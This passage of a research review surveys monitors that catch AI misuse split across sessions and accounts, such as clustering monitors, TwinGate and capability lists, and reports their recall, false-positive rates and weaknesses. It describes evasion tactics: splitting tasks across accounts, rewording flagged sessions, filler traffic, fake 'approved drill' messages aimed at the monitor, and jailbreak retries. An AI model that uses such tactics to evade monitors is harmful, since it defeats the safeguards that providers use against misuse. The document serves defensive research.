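Brown and colleagues solved this by keeping the most suspicious requests instead of the newest. A classifier scores each request as it arrives, and the monitor stores the 30 with the highest scores from the account's whole history. A second model then reads these 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service denies all further requests. Most of the filler is never stored, however much the attacker sends.

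In tests on simulated accounts with 10 to 400 past requests, this raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC of the specially trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama Guard is a far smaller model, and identifying what 30 requests have in common probably takes more general ability than scoring one.

An AUC of 0.86 overstates how useful the monitor would be, because AUC averages performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all honest users. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless users followed two bell curves of equal width. A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would then catch about 21% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 6% at a rate of 0.1%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but a provider still needs to know the recall at a very low false positive rate, which can't be determined from AUC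 alone.

Brown and colleagues also found that enough filler still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried. This may be partly due to how the store works. An honest biologist with 400 past requests is judged on the 30 that look worst, and those will generally look worse than the worst 30 of 50. Unless the monitor adjusts for how much someone uses the service, it will tend to flag the busiest users.

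### Listing what a user has obtained

*Magnet*, by Isak and Dressman, starts from the observation that a cover story can disguise what a user intends, while the finished work is harder to disguise. Its detector ignores the user's requests and tracks what the AI has produced for them. It works in four steps:

1. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions.
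2. After each session, a language model reads the AI's outputs and marks every listed capability that they contain. The result is a binary vector, a row of ones and zeros with one place per capability.
3. The detector combines all of a user's vectors by taking their union, so a capability counts as obtained if any session produced it.
4. It flags the user when the union covers a chosen fraction of the list for any one attack.

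Suppose an attack has four parts, and a user's first session gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the second gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and the third repeats (1, 0, 0, 0). The union is (1, 0, 1, 0), or two parts out of four. Repeated parts don't change the union, and neither do harmless sessions, which add only zeros. The flag is also easy for a human reviewer to check, because it lists the parts the user has obtained.

Isak and Dressman first measured how much attackers gain by spreading the work over sessions. They tested nine models on two harmful tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. Each run presented the same parts of a task in one of three ways, and each combination of model, task and presentation was run 20 times, for 1,080 runs in total. A run succeeded if its outputs met at least half of the items on a checklist for the finished product. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when all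 the parts came in a single message, 26% when they came one after another in one conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions, so the models' safeguards, and not just their skill, account for some of the difference. Results varied widely between models, and two tasks are too few to show how well splitting would work for misuse in general.

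For the detection test, Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios. The harmless ones mixed real ChatGPT conversations with failed attacks. They compared their detector with one that judged each session separately and one that selected a user's 20 most suspicious messages for a model to read together. The published percentages match a set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios, with these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | False alarms | False positive rate |
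|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 1.8% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 4.2% |
| The capability list | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | 3.6% |

Looking across sessions made a large difference. The two ways of doing it differed by only five attacks out of 168, which could easily be luck.

Isak and Dressman argue that their capability list is harder to manipulate than a selection of 20 messages, which an attacker could fill with copies of one suspicious message, pushing out the rest. They tested this by repeating one session's messages up to 25 times in 100 attacks. Recall dropped from 59% to 43% for the selected messages and from 73% to 66% for the list. But with 15 copies, the selected messages reached 71% and the list only 62%. Because the list is a union, copies in principle can't remove anything from it, so its changes in recall suggest that the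 measurements are noisy. A provider could weaken this attack by deleting near-identical messages before selecting the 20.

The union never drops old entries, a drawback that these tests barely address. A freelance web developer may build a login form in March, write code for sending newsletters in June and set up hosting in October. After a few years, the account could contain most parts of a phishing kit. Letting old entries expire would protect the developer, but also an attacker who waits. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attackers' histories, with little effect on accuracy, but that doesn't show what happens to honest users with long histories in sensitive trades.

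### Full history or a short selection

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether it is best to give a capable model the user's entire history and let it find the connections. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions with an AI agent in a role such as customer support, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios are ordinary work. The other half deliberately resemble attacks, for example a long run of routine approvals that ends with a request for one more.

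The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the monitor in three ways. It read each session separately, or the full history at once, or 50 messages that a ranking program had selected because they were the most unexpected. Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote every attack session that the monitor had flagged on its own, with up to six attempts and the monitor's criticism to learn from. It had to keep concrete details such as web addresses and file names. The table gives the number of scenarios flagged:

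| What the monitor read | Original attacks (of 26) | Rewritten attacks (of 26) | Ordinary work (of 14) | Harmless lookalikes (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Before the rewriting, the monitor without memory caught every attack, so detecting them didn't require memory. It also flagged 9 of the 14 harmless lookalikes. Only the rewritten version tests what the benchmark is meant to test.

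Reading the full history was a poor defence against the rewritten attacks. The full-history monitor caught five of the 12 that the session-by-session monitor now missed, but missed six that the session-by-session monitor still caught. The histories filled less than 15% of what the model can read at once, so no evidence was cut off. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution. The rewriter usually presented a session as authorised work, such as a scheduled test, and a few suspicious sessions among dozens of apparently authorised ones looked like normal untidiness.

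Long histories are also risky because users wrote much of the text and can use it to mislead the monitor. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench end with a message telling the monitor that everything earlier was an approved drill. If the monitor then withdraws its flag, the benchmark counts a miss. A monitor can't check such a claim from the conversation, so it should give the claim no weight.

The monitor did best with the 50 selected messages, catching 19 rewritten attacks and raising the fewest false alarms. It caught seven attacks that it missed with the full history, and the reverse happened once. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Azarafrooz calls all the numbers directional and notes that the monitor and the rewriter come from the same company. Still, the result fits with Brown and colleagues' store of 30 requests. In both experiments,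 a short selection of suspicious material helped a model more than a long, mostly innocent history.

### What real traffic would change

None of these experiments can show whether a monitor is accurate enough for a large AI service. Suppose one user in 1,000 is harmful, and the capability list performs as well as it did in its test. Among 100,000 users, it would raise 75 true flags and nearly 3,600 false ones, a precision of about 2%. It might still be useful as a first screen if the service can look more closely at nearly 4% of its users.

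The tests are also too small to confirm a very low false positive rate. Even if a detector had raised no false alarms on 168 harmless scenarios, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%. To show that a monitor raises at most one false alarm per 15,000 harmless cases, researchers would need to test it on about 45,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Only providers are likely to have that many realistic account histories. The test cases would also need to include many honest users whose work resembles misuse, because such lookalikes caused far more false alarms in CSTM-Bench than ordinary work did.

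Most of the monitors were also built with advance knowledge of the attacks. *Magnet* can detect only attacks whose parts an expert has already listed. A provider can make good lists for familiar crimes such as phishing, but a new kind of misuse would go unnoticed until someone described it. Brown and colleagues trained their classifier on attacks from the same model that produced the test attacks.

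Few of the attackers adapted to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues did let a model rewrite transcripts to avoid detection, and for split tasks it succeeded in at most 2 of 40 cases. But the model could change only how the agent described its actions, not the actions or the user's requests. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with *SLEIGHT-Bench* (Najt, Toft and colleagues, 2026), which tests monitors on agents that try to do harm unnoticed. There, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false positive rate missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials of each. Human misusers choose every request they send, so they have much more freedom than the rewriting model. Their success rate against a monitor they have studied is probably well above 2 in 40.

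These monitors all depend on knowing that the requests come from one user. Sun and colleagues note that they perform well when they have access to the whole history from which the attacker collects answers. If someone obtains the five parts of a phishing kit through five accounts, each account's history contains only one part. A threshold low enough to flag a single part would also flag anyone who had asked for a login page.

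## Experiments on monitors that link many accounts

If five accounts each obtain one part of a phishing kit, a provider can try to connect them through a shared payment card, device or network address, as *Magnet* suggests. A careful attacker uses different ones for each account, which leaves the monitor with only the content of the requests. Two monitors published in 2026 group requests from different users by their apparent purpose, and both caught most of the campaigns in their own tests. But neither can identify who collects the answers, so both depend on attackers requesting things that honest users rarely request.

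### What separate accounts still have in common

Accounts are easiest to link when they all do the same thing. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations by meaning. The tool found many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and others that all generated search-engine keywords on one topic. Staff investigated and concluded that both groups were coordinated.

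A split task is harder to spot because its accounts ask for different things, though they may still share habits. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link prompt injection attacks that one person had made on AI agents run by separate teams. They compared the order in which each agent used its tools and small features of the writing, such as punctuation. Including timing did not improve the comparison. Two sessions from the same campaign looked more alike than two unrelated sessions 82% of the time, while detectors built to judge single sessions did little better than chance at this task.

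So the signal is real but weak. Because unrelated pairs of sessions vastly outnumber related ones, most links would be false at this accuracy. The attacks were also often variants of one instruction, which probably resemble each other more than the parts of a split task do.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

To block a campaign while it is under way, a monitor has to find related requests within moments. Regrouping all stored traffic after every request would take far too long. The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues keeps a running set of clusters instead, and handles each request in five steps:

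1. A stateless monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A second model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores the request, drops duplicates and ranks its contents by suspicion score.
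5. If the new request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious stored ones. It then allows or refuses the new request.

Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and four accounts each send a related request that scores 0.35. No single request would justify a refusal, and the first three add up to only 1.05. The fourth brings the total to 1.4, which triggers the review.

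A provider could use a stronger model for the review than for the first scores. The experiments used GPT-4.1 mini for both, so any improvement came from what the model read, not from greater ability. For the review, the model was instructed to treat similar evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one session. That makes sense in a test where every hacking exercise counts as misuse, but on a real service, forty students working on the same security assignment would also produce a cluster of suspicious requests from different accounts.

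### What clustering added

The test attacks used a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, to plan hacking exercises and hand the pieces to copies of GPT-5.2, which never saw the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of ten hard exercises alone. With ten helpers it solved 40%, or 37% when it disguised the pieces as ordinary engineering work. With twenty helpers and the same disguise it solved 20%, so splitting a task more finely can also lower the attacker's success rate.

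Brown and colleagues then hid 50 such attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with new harmless records:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
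| 100 | Stateless | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. To catch 85% of the campaigns, the clustering monitor disturbed fewer than half as many honest conversations as the stateless one. But it would still disturb many harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, it would refuse something in about 400 of 27,200 while catching about 33 of the 50 campaigns.

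In an earlier comparison at modest false positive rates, a stateless monitor caught only about 20% of attacks spread across accounts. In the main test it caught 55% to 75%, so many of the attacks' pieces must have looked suspicious on their own.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the gap in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points with the smaller background and about 11 with the larger one, at different false positive rates. But it does show that the false positive rate at about 85% recall rises from around 3% with the smaller background to 4.3% with the larger one. A likely reason is that more harmless requests happen to land in the same clusters as the attack. Nobody has tested the monitor with 10,000 or more harmless conversations for each harmful one.

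At 85% recall, clustering also cut time to detection by about a third, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. These figures appear to be 99th percentiles, so they describe the slowest detections, not typical ones. The comparison also somewhat favours clustering, because the stateless monitor caught only 68.3% of campaigns at the setting used, and each missed campaign's full length counts as its detection time.

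About 99% of requests needed only the first four steps, which added almost no delay. The rest had to wait for the language model's review.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Over the two months, the six testers made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had much more help than a real attacker would, because they could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment and could reset the monitor's memory.

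The monitor had two main weaknesses. Superficial changes in wording could scatter one campaign's requests across several neighbouring clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor check several nearby clusters at once and by ranking the stored requests so that only the most suspicious reached the reviewer.

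Some testers tried to deceive the reviewer with fake approvals and safety verdicts. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. Brown and colleagues report that, for attacks spread over accounts, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had more related material from other sessions. More material from the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand words.

The trend also held for ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers because they had built the monitor for split tasks. Testers who failed under one user ID tended to try a variant under another, and the monitor grouped the variants in the same cluster. Repeated attempts therefore leave traces even when the accounts share no identifier, though an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt leaves much less to find. The traces were probably denser than on a real service, since six people spent two months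 attacking a limited set of exercises.

### TwinGate and the purpose of a request

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a harder setting, in which the monitor receives one anonymous stream of requests, with no accounts, sessions or network addresses. The monitor has to link requests that belong together using only their text.

Ordinary embeddings group texts by topic, so they can miss a split task whose parts cover several topics. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders, small models that produce embeddings. One is trained to group fragments by harmful purpose. The other is an ordinary encoder that keeps harmless questions from being mistaken for misuse when people ask them repeatedly.

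The data for the special training included 8,681 harmful goals, which three models had split into fragments. The same three models also split about 250,000 harmless goals, so that the encoder couldn't simply learn to recognise their style. Another 600,000 or so harmless requests stood alone. For a harmful fragment with embedding *z*, and another fragment of the same goal with embedding *z*⁺, the training minimises

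−log [exp(*z* · *z*⁺/τ) / Σ exp(*z* · *z*ⱼ/τ)]

The product *z* · *z*⁺ measures similarity, the sum covers all the other texts in the training batch, and τ controls how strongly the training separates close neighbours. Minimising this value pulls fragments of the same harmful goal together and pushes everything else away from them. Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so nothing pulls them towards each other. When the researchers also grouped harmless requests by goal, performance fell sharply.

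The training also includes each harmful goal written out in full. Two fragments on different topics may have no obvious connection, but if both end up near the full goal, they also end up near each other. Leaving out the full goals made detection considerably worse.

When a request arrives, TwinGate applies three rules in order:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds an earlier request with nearly the same meaning, the new request gets the same verdict.
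2. Otherwise, if the specially trained encoder finds any earlier request close enough in purpose, TwinGate blocks the new one.
3. Otherwise, TwinGate allows it.

The first rule stops a popular harmless question from looking like a coordinated attack. It also means that if TwinGate wrongly blocks a question once, it will block later users who ask the same thing.

On harmful goals that were not in the training data, TwinGate had a recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%. It first blocked a request at fragment 2.65 on average, so a typical attacker had already received one or two answers. Sun, Li and colleagues also tried waiting for two or three similar earlier requests before blocking. Recall fell to 73% with two and 51% with three, and the first block came later, at fragments 3.40 and 4.11.

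TwinGate worked almost as well when one of the three splitting models was absent from training. But all the attacks came from the same splitting program, and the harmful goals came from publicly available safety benchmarks, so TwinGate could perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

The false positive rate may also depend on the amount of traffic. TwinGate searches its entire memory for the closest match, which can get closer but never farther as requests are added. A threshold that blocks 0.2% of harmless requests in a test may therefore block more on a busier service. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) also retrieves earlier requests by purpose, but instead of relying on similarity alone, it passes them to a classifier, which could in principle reject accidental matches.

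### How much TwinGate can remember

TwinGate handles over 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, but memory limits it more than speed. One processor with 40 GB of memory can hold about 6 million past requests, and at 7 million the slowest responses became much slower. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second, 6 million requests arrive in 100 minutes, and an attacker could easily wait longer than that.

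Sun, Li and colleagues reduced the storage needed by merging similar requests and discarding those that had gone longest without a match. They then placed the fragments of each attack as far apart in the stream as possible. Detection remained nearly as good when the memory could hold 25% of all the traffic, but declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%.

For a large service receiving 1,000 requests per second, a quarter of 30 days' traffic is about 650 million requests, over 100 times what one processor can hold. Merging might save more space in practice, because real traffic is more repetitive than the test data, from which the researchers had removed duplicates. The provider would still have to keep a record derived from nearly everyone's requests.

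### Attackers who know how TwinGate works

Sun, Li and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded, because one blocked fragment counts as a catch even if the attacker goes on to finish the task. Their attacking program, which chooses each request based on the previous answers, succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% against TwinGate. Rewording every fragment raised the success rate against TwinGate to 16%. It reached 18% when attackers had a full copy of the specially trained encoder and used it to make their requests look unlike earlier blocked ones.

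Giving the attackers more attempts hardly helped, because each failed attempt stayed in TwinGate's memory and made the next fragment easier to recognise. This matches what Brown and colleagues saw in their two-month exercise. Another test covered attackers who try to get honest users blocked. It filled the memory with altered copies of questions that honest users were about to ask, but the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%.

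### What the theoretical bounds assume

Sun, Li and colleagues support these results with two theorems. Under the first, if TwinGate blocks any fragment within an angle *r* of an earlier one, and all useful fragments lie within an angle *R* of the harmful goal, at most (2*R*/*r*)^*d* fragments can avoid detection, where *d* is the number of dimensions in which they can vary.

This limit is usually too high to be useful. If *R* equals *r*, it allows 8 fragments in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten, and many harmful tasks need fewer than 8. The formula is also slightly wrong because it ignores the space at the edges. On a line, when *R* equals *r*, three fragments fit, one in the middle and one at each end, but the formula allows only two. The standard bound, (1 + 2*R*/*r*)^*d*, allows 27 fragments in three dimensions.

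The theorem also assumes that all useful fragments lie close to the goal. The encoder is trained to place them there, but training can't guarantee this for a goal that wasn't in the training data.

The second theorem concerns how many attempts an attacker needs to find fragments that pass. It assumes that each fragment already sent rules out a share γ of the remaining usable wordings, so finding the *i*-th fragment takes about 1/(1 − γ)^(*i* − 1) attempts. If γ is one half, the fifth fragment takes 16 attempts and the twentieth takes over 500,000. Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that very fine splitting is impractical. That may be right, but a task split into five pieces would still take few attempts unless γ was close to 1. The calculation also assumes that each earlier fragment rules out wordings independently and that the attacker picks wordings at random, but real attackers can learn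 from what the service blocks.

Neither theorem accounts for the rule that similar requests get the same verdict. If an honest user has already received an answer to a question, TwinGate allows an attacker's version of it without checking its purpose. In tests, attacks that mixed harmful text with harmless text succeeded at most 10% of the time. But a well-split task consists of questions that honest people ask, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise them.

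### Comparing the two monitors

TwinGate's false positive rate of under 0.2% looks much better than the 1.47% of the clustering monitor, but the two percentages measure different things:

| | Clustering monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Requests, agent actions and separate sessions | Text of requests only |
| Test attacks | Hacking exercises carried out by AI agents | Split versions of harmful requests from public benchmarks |
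| What counts as a catch | One refusal anywhere in a campaign | One blocked fragment of a harmful goal |
| What counts as a false positive | A harmless conversation with any refusal | A single harmless request blocked |

If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests and its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation of ten requests has a 2% chance of at least one false block, slightly more than 1.47%. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same users, which would lower that chance, while long agent sessions would raise it. The recall figures can't be ranked either, because the attacks differ so much.

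### A later test with honest lookalikes

Two of TwinGate's authors, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, later co-wrote *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which proves that no monitor can tell from its own records who combines the answers. For its experiments, Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless programming requests whose answers supplied the same pieces that attackers needed. When they limited false blocks to 1% of these requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic, adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor blocked no attacks.

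This wasn't a fair replication of either system. The adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of each request, though a typical attack request had about 1,300. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate could partly separate sensitive requests from ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.78. It still couldn't separate attackers from honest users who wanted the same piece, and its scores were too close together for any threshold to work within the limits. The original clustering monitor might well have done better than the adapted one, which used a very small model as its reviewer, showed it at most 400 characters of each request and left out the agent's actions and replies.

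A more convincing result came from a monitor that always correctly identified which piece each request supplied. It kept one list for the whole service and refused any request that would complete a harmful task. It stopped every attack, but it also refused about 22% of the honest requests for those pieces. The original tests of TwinGate and the clustering monitor didn't include honest users asking for the same pieces as the attackers, so they probably overstate both systems' precision on sensitive subjects.

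Sun and colleagues also found that retries helped attackers. In conditions chosen to favour the defence, two simpler monitors held attack success to 9% and 0% on the first attempt. With one retry per piece, success rose to about 99% against both. This seems to contradict the TwinGate tests, in which extra attempts hardly mattered. The failed attempts against TwinGate probably still resembled harmful fragments, so remembering them helped. In the later experiment, each retry used wording that could equally have come from an honest user, so blocking one attempt did not help the monitor detect the next.

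## Experiments on detecting probing before an attack

The monitors in the last two sections look for pieces of a harmful task or repeated attempts at one, but someone probing a model may send neither. The pupil who asks an AI tutor for a limerick and then a paragraph about a hamster, to see where it starts refusing, does nothing wrong until they use what they learned to get an assigned essay written. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that researchers have built language-model monitors with memory mainly to catch task splitting. Few studies test whether low-stakes probing predicts later misuse. The nearest evidence comes from chat logs and from two older fields, image recognition and network security.

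### What people do after a refusal

Someone testing a safeguard will probably try again after a refusal, so the next message is a good place to look for probing. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined such messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The study mainly aimed to measure whether refusals drive users away, but it also used an AI model to sort 3,046 messages sent straight after a refusal. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% used jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or threats. When the chatbot had answered instead of refusing, only 6.5% of the next messages used jailbreak tactics.

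These percentages describe only the people who wrote again. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, so users who didn't care much about the answer had probably left. Honest people also reword a question when a model has misunderstood it. The study stops at the next message, so it can't show whether the persistent users later misused anything.

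Models choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can be refused one day and answered the next. Kireyev compared pairs of nearly identical prompts, one refused and one answered. In the three largest WildChat samples, both prompts came from the same network address in 77% to 84% of the pairs, which suggests that many people sent almost the same prompt more than once. In the sample for GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. Such a message contains no new wording for a monitor to judge, but a monitor that counts attempts would detect it.

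*JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool for searching chat logs. An expert used it to search WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced harmful content, and the filter returned 503 conversations. So the pattern exists, but measuring how well a refusal predicts misuse would also require counting the people who gave up after a refusal and those who never meant any harm.

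There is better evidence that some people who misuse a service once do it again. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) analyses image requests to the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Of 19,998 users who asked for images, 839 were responsible for 1,526 confirmed cases of intimate pictures of people who had not consented. Only 170 of these users had more than one confirmed case, but they accounted for 857 of the cases. If X had stopped each user after the first confirmed case, it could have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, provided that it recognised every first case at once and nobody opened a new account. But the first request in each of these series was already abusive, and to catch someone probing before an attack, a provider needs to find warning signs in requests that are not abusive.

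### Detecting repeated queries by their similarity

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier wants to change a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives it the wrong label. Without access to the classifier's inner workings, the attacker works by trial and error, sending many slightly different versions, often tens of thousands, and using each answer to choose the next change. The whole series of queries looks unusual, even though a single query reveals little.

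Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed flagging accounts whose queries are too similar. Their detector converts each image an account submits into a shorter list of numbers, then flags the account if that list is too close to those from its earlier images. The original detector kept a separate history for each account, so attackers could avoid it by using several accounts.

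*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each image with those from all users. Comparing full images would take too long, so it uses fingerprints. It rounds the pixel values to remove tiny changes, then calculates a short code for each small stretch of the image. It checks a random selection of these codes against a shared database and flags the image if enough of them match those of an earlier image.

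*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can make their queries less alike without ruining the search. Both defences rely on this being impossible. The paper's attacker first tests the detector to learn how different two queries have to be to escape detection, and then keeps its queries that far apart. Good results against unprepared attackers therefore don't show that a similarity detector is secure.

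A defender can respond by treating less similar images as related, but this also flags more honest users, such as someone who uploads stills from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reduce these false alarms by also looking at how the classifier's scores change over time. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the classifier's confidence in the original label tends to drift in one direction. Stills of a quiet car park may be just as similar to one another, but their scores merely fluctuate. The detector works in two steps:

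1. It finds runs of similar images, using fingerprints with a secret random element that makes them harder for attackers to predict.
2. Once a run contains at least 15 images, it applies a standard statistical test of whether earlier scores in the run help to predict later ones. If they do, it flags the run.

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. They did this for five kinds of attack and two image collections, CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and ImageNet, whose images are larger. These are the averages over the five kinds of attack:

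| Detector | Recall, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Recall, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity plus score changes | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight would do better on most services than it did in the first row, because camera stills made up two-sevenths of the harmless images and caused most of its false flags. The tuned version avoided these flags but missed a third of the attack queries on one collection and nearly half on the other. Adding the score test almost removed this trade-off. Still, the new detector's false positive rate on ImageNet reached 9% for one kind of attack, which is too high for a large service to block every user it flags. These false positives occurred partly because some unrelated photographs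 have similar backgrounds.

On average, the detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That is fast when an attack takes tens of thousands of queries, but it wouldn't stop someone who learns enough from ten, because the detector's second step requires at least 15. Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstood the adaptive attack from Feng and colleagues. However, they ran this test themselves, and the weaknesses of earlier defences were only revealed when outsiders tested them.

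### Automated searches against language models

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that an automated search against a deployed classifier took about 660,000 queries and raised many flags. Monitoring across requests might catch such a search.

Sabolić and colleagues tested that possibility with a version of the clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues had built for split tasks. In this version, the language model reviews any cluster that reaches five requests, and if it judges the cluster harmful, the monitor blocks every later request added to that cluster. The researchers ran two automated search methods on 35 harmful requests and counted a success whenever the monitor let a disguised version through. The two methods succeeded on 77% and 80% of the requests when the monitor had no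 memory, and on 0% and 9% when it used clustering.

The clustering monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as the monitor without memory. These mistakes would mostly affect people who ask about subjects the monitor has blocked. When the researchers adapted the searches to the clustering monitor, their success rate rose to as much as 100%. As with image classifiers, checking for similarity stopped only attackers who did not plan for it.

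Similarity is probably even less useful against low-stakes probing. An automated search keeps working on one request, so its queries are similar. The pupil's requests involving the limerick, the hamster and the invented king share no topic, and the pupil might send only six such requests in a month.

Many of a prober's requests may lie close to the safeguard's limit. Lee and colleagues describe an image detector based on this idea, which flags accounts that send many images near the boundary between two of the classifier's labels. An AI provider could try something similar, because a classifier can score each request even if the user only learns whether it went through. An account whose scores climb to the limit and then stay just below it might deserve a closer look. But a nurse or a crime novelist may send requests near the limit for whole days, so the provider would have to test such a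 monitor on people like them first.

### Do scans come before attacks on networks?

Network security has a clearer equivalent of probing in the port scan, which tries many of a computer's ports, the numbered entry points for services such as email, to see which ones respond. The sequential test from Jung and colleagues (2004) recognises scanners well because most of their connections fail. But it only detects scanning, and a visitor who scans may never attack.

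In *An Experimental Evaluation to Determine if Port Scans Are Precursors to an Attack*, Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005) left two computers exposed on a busy university network for 48 days and recorded the scans and attacks that each outside address directed at them. More than half of the attacks came without any scan first, so watching for scans would have given a defender no warning of them.

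Port scans alone were a poor predictor of an attack, but they were much better when combined with vulnerability scans, which check services for known weaknesses. In an AI service, the closest parallel to a lone port scan might be a single refusal, and the closest parallel to the combination might be a series of varied tests of the same safeguard. The network data doesn't show that the same pattern would hold for AI services.

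The study probably missed some connections between scans and attacks. It matched them by address, so if someone scanned from one machine and attacked from another, the attack appeared to have no scan before it. An AI provider has the same difficulty when a person tests its safeguards under one account and misuses the model under another. Linking the two is even harder if probers share what they learn, because the people who use that knowledge may never have probed.

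### How benchmarks treat refused attempts

Developers usually improve monitors by testing them on labelled examples, so it matters how a benchmark labels someone who asks for something harmful and doesn't get it. Two of the benchmarks from the earlier experiments label at least some of these cases as harmless.

The harmless half of *Magnet*'s test apparently included failed attacks, and an attack could fail because the model refused. So someone who repeatedly tries to build a phishing kit and is refused each time can count as harmless, and flagging them counts as a false positive. This labeling suits a detector designed to track what users have obtained, but some of the false positives may have been reasonable suspicions about people trying to do harm.

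In a separate study of refusals, Pramod and colleagues made three altered versions of each of 548 harmful transcripts, in which the agent follows the original up to some point and then refuses. If it refuses at the first harmful step, the benchmark counts any flag as a false positive. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these cases, far above the benchmark's 10% limit. The monitor that judged overall intent gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10 on most models.

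Pramod and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they want a monitor to judge what the agent does, not how harmful the conversation sounds. They are right about monitors meant to stop an agent, since an agent that has refused doesn't need stopping. But for a monitor that follows accounts over time, a record that a user asked for a fraudulent email is useful. If developers train monitors to do well on these cases, the monitors will learn to ignore refused attempts, which are often the only trace that probing leaves. The benchmark also can't reward a monitor for noticing early signs, because flags before the harm window earn no credit for timing.

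The same benchmark also labels refused prompt injections as harmless, which is fair in this case because a flag on the user's record would punish the victim of the injection.

There is a good argument for the benchmarks' approach even when the user did make the harmful request. A refused request has done no harm, and flagging it may interrupt someone or send a private conversation to a human reviewer. Many of the people flagged will also be innocent. Pramod and colleagues warn that their monitors would flag many users whose requests the model was about to decline anyway.

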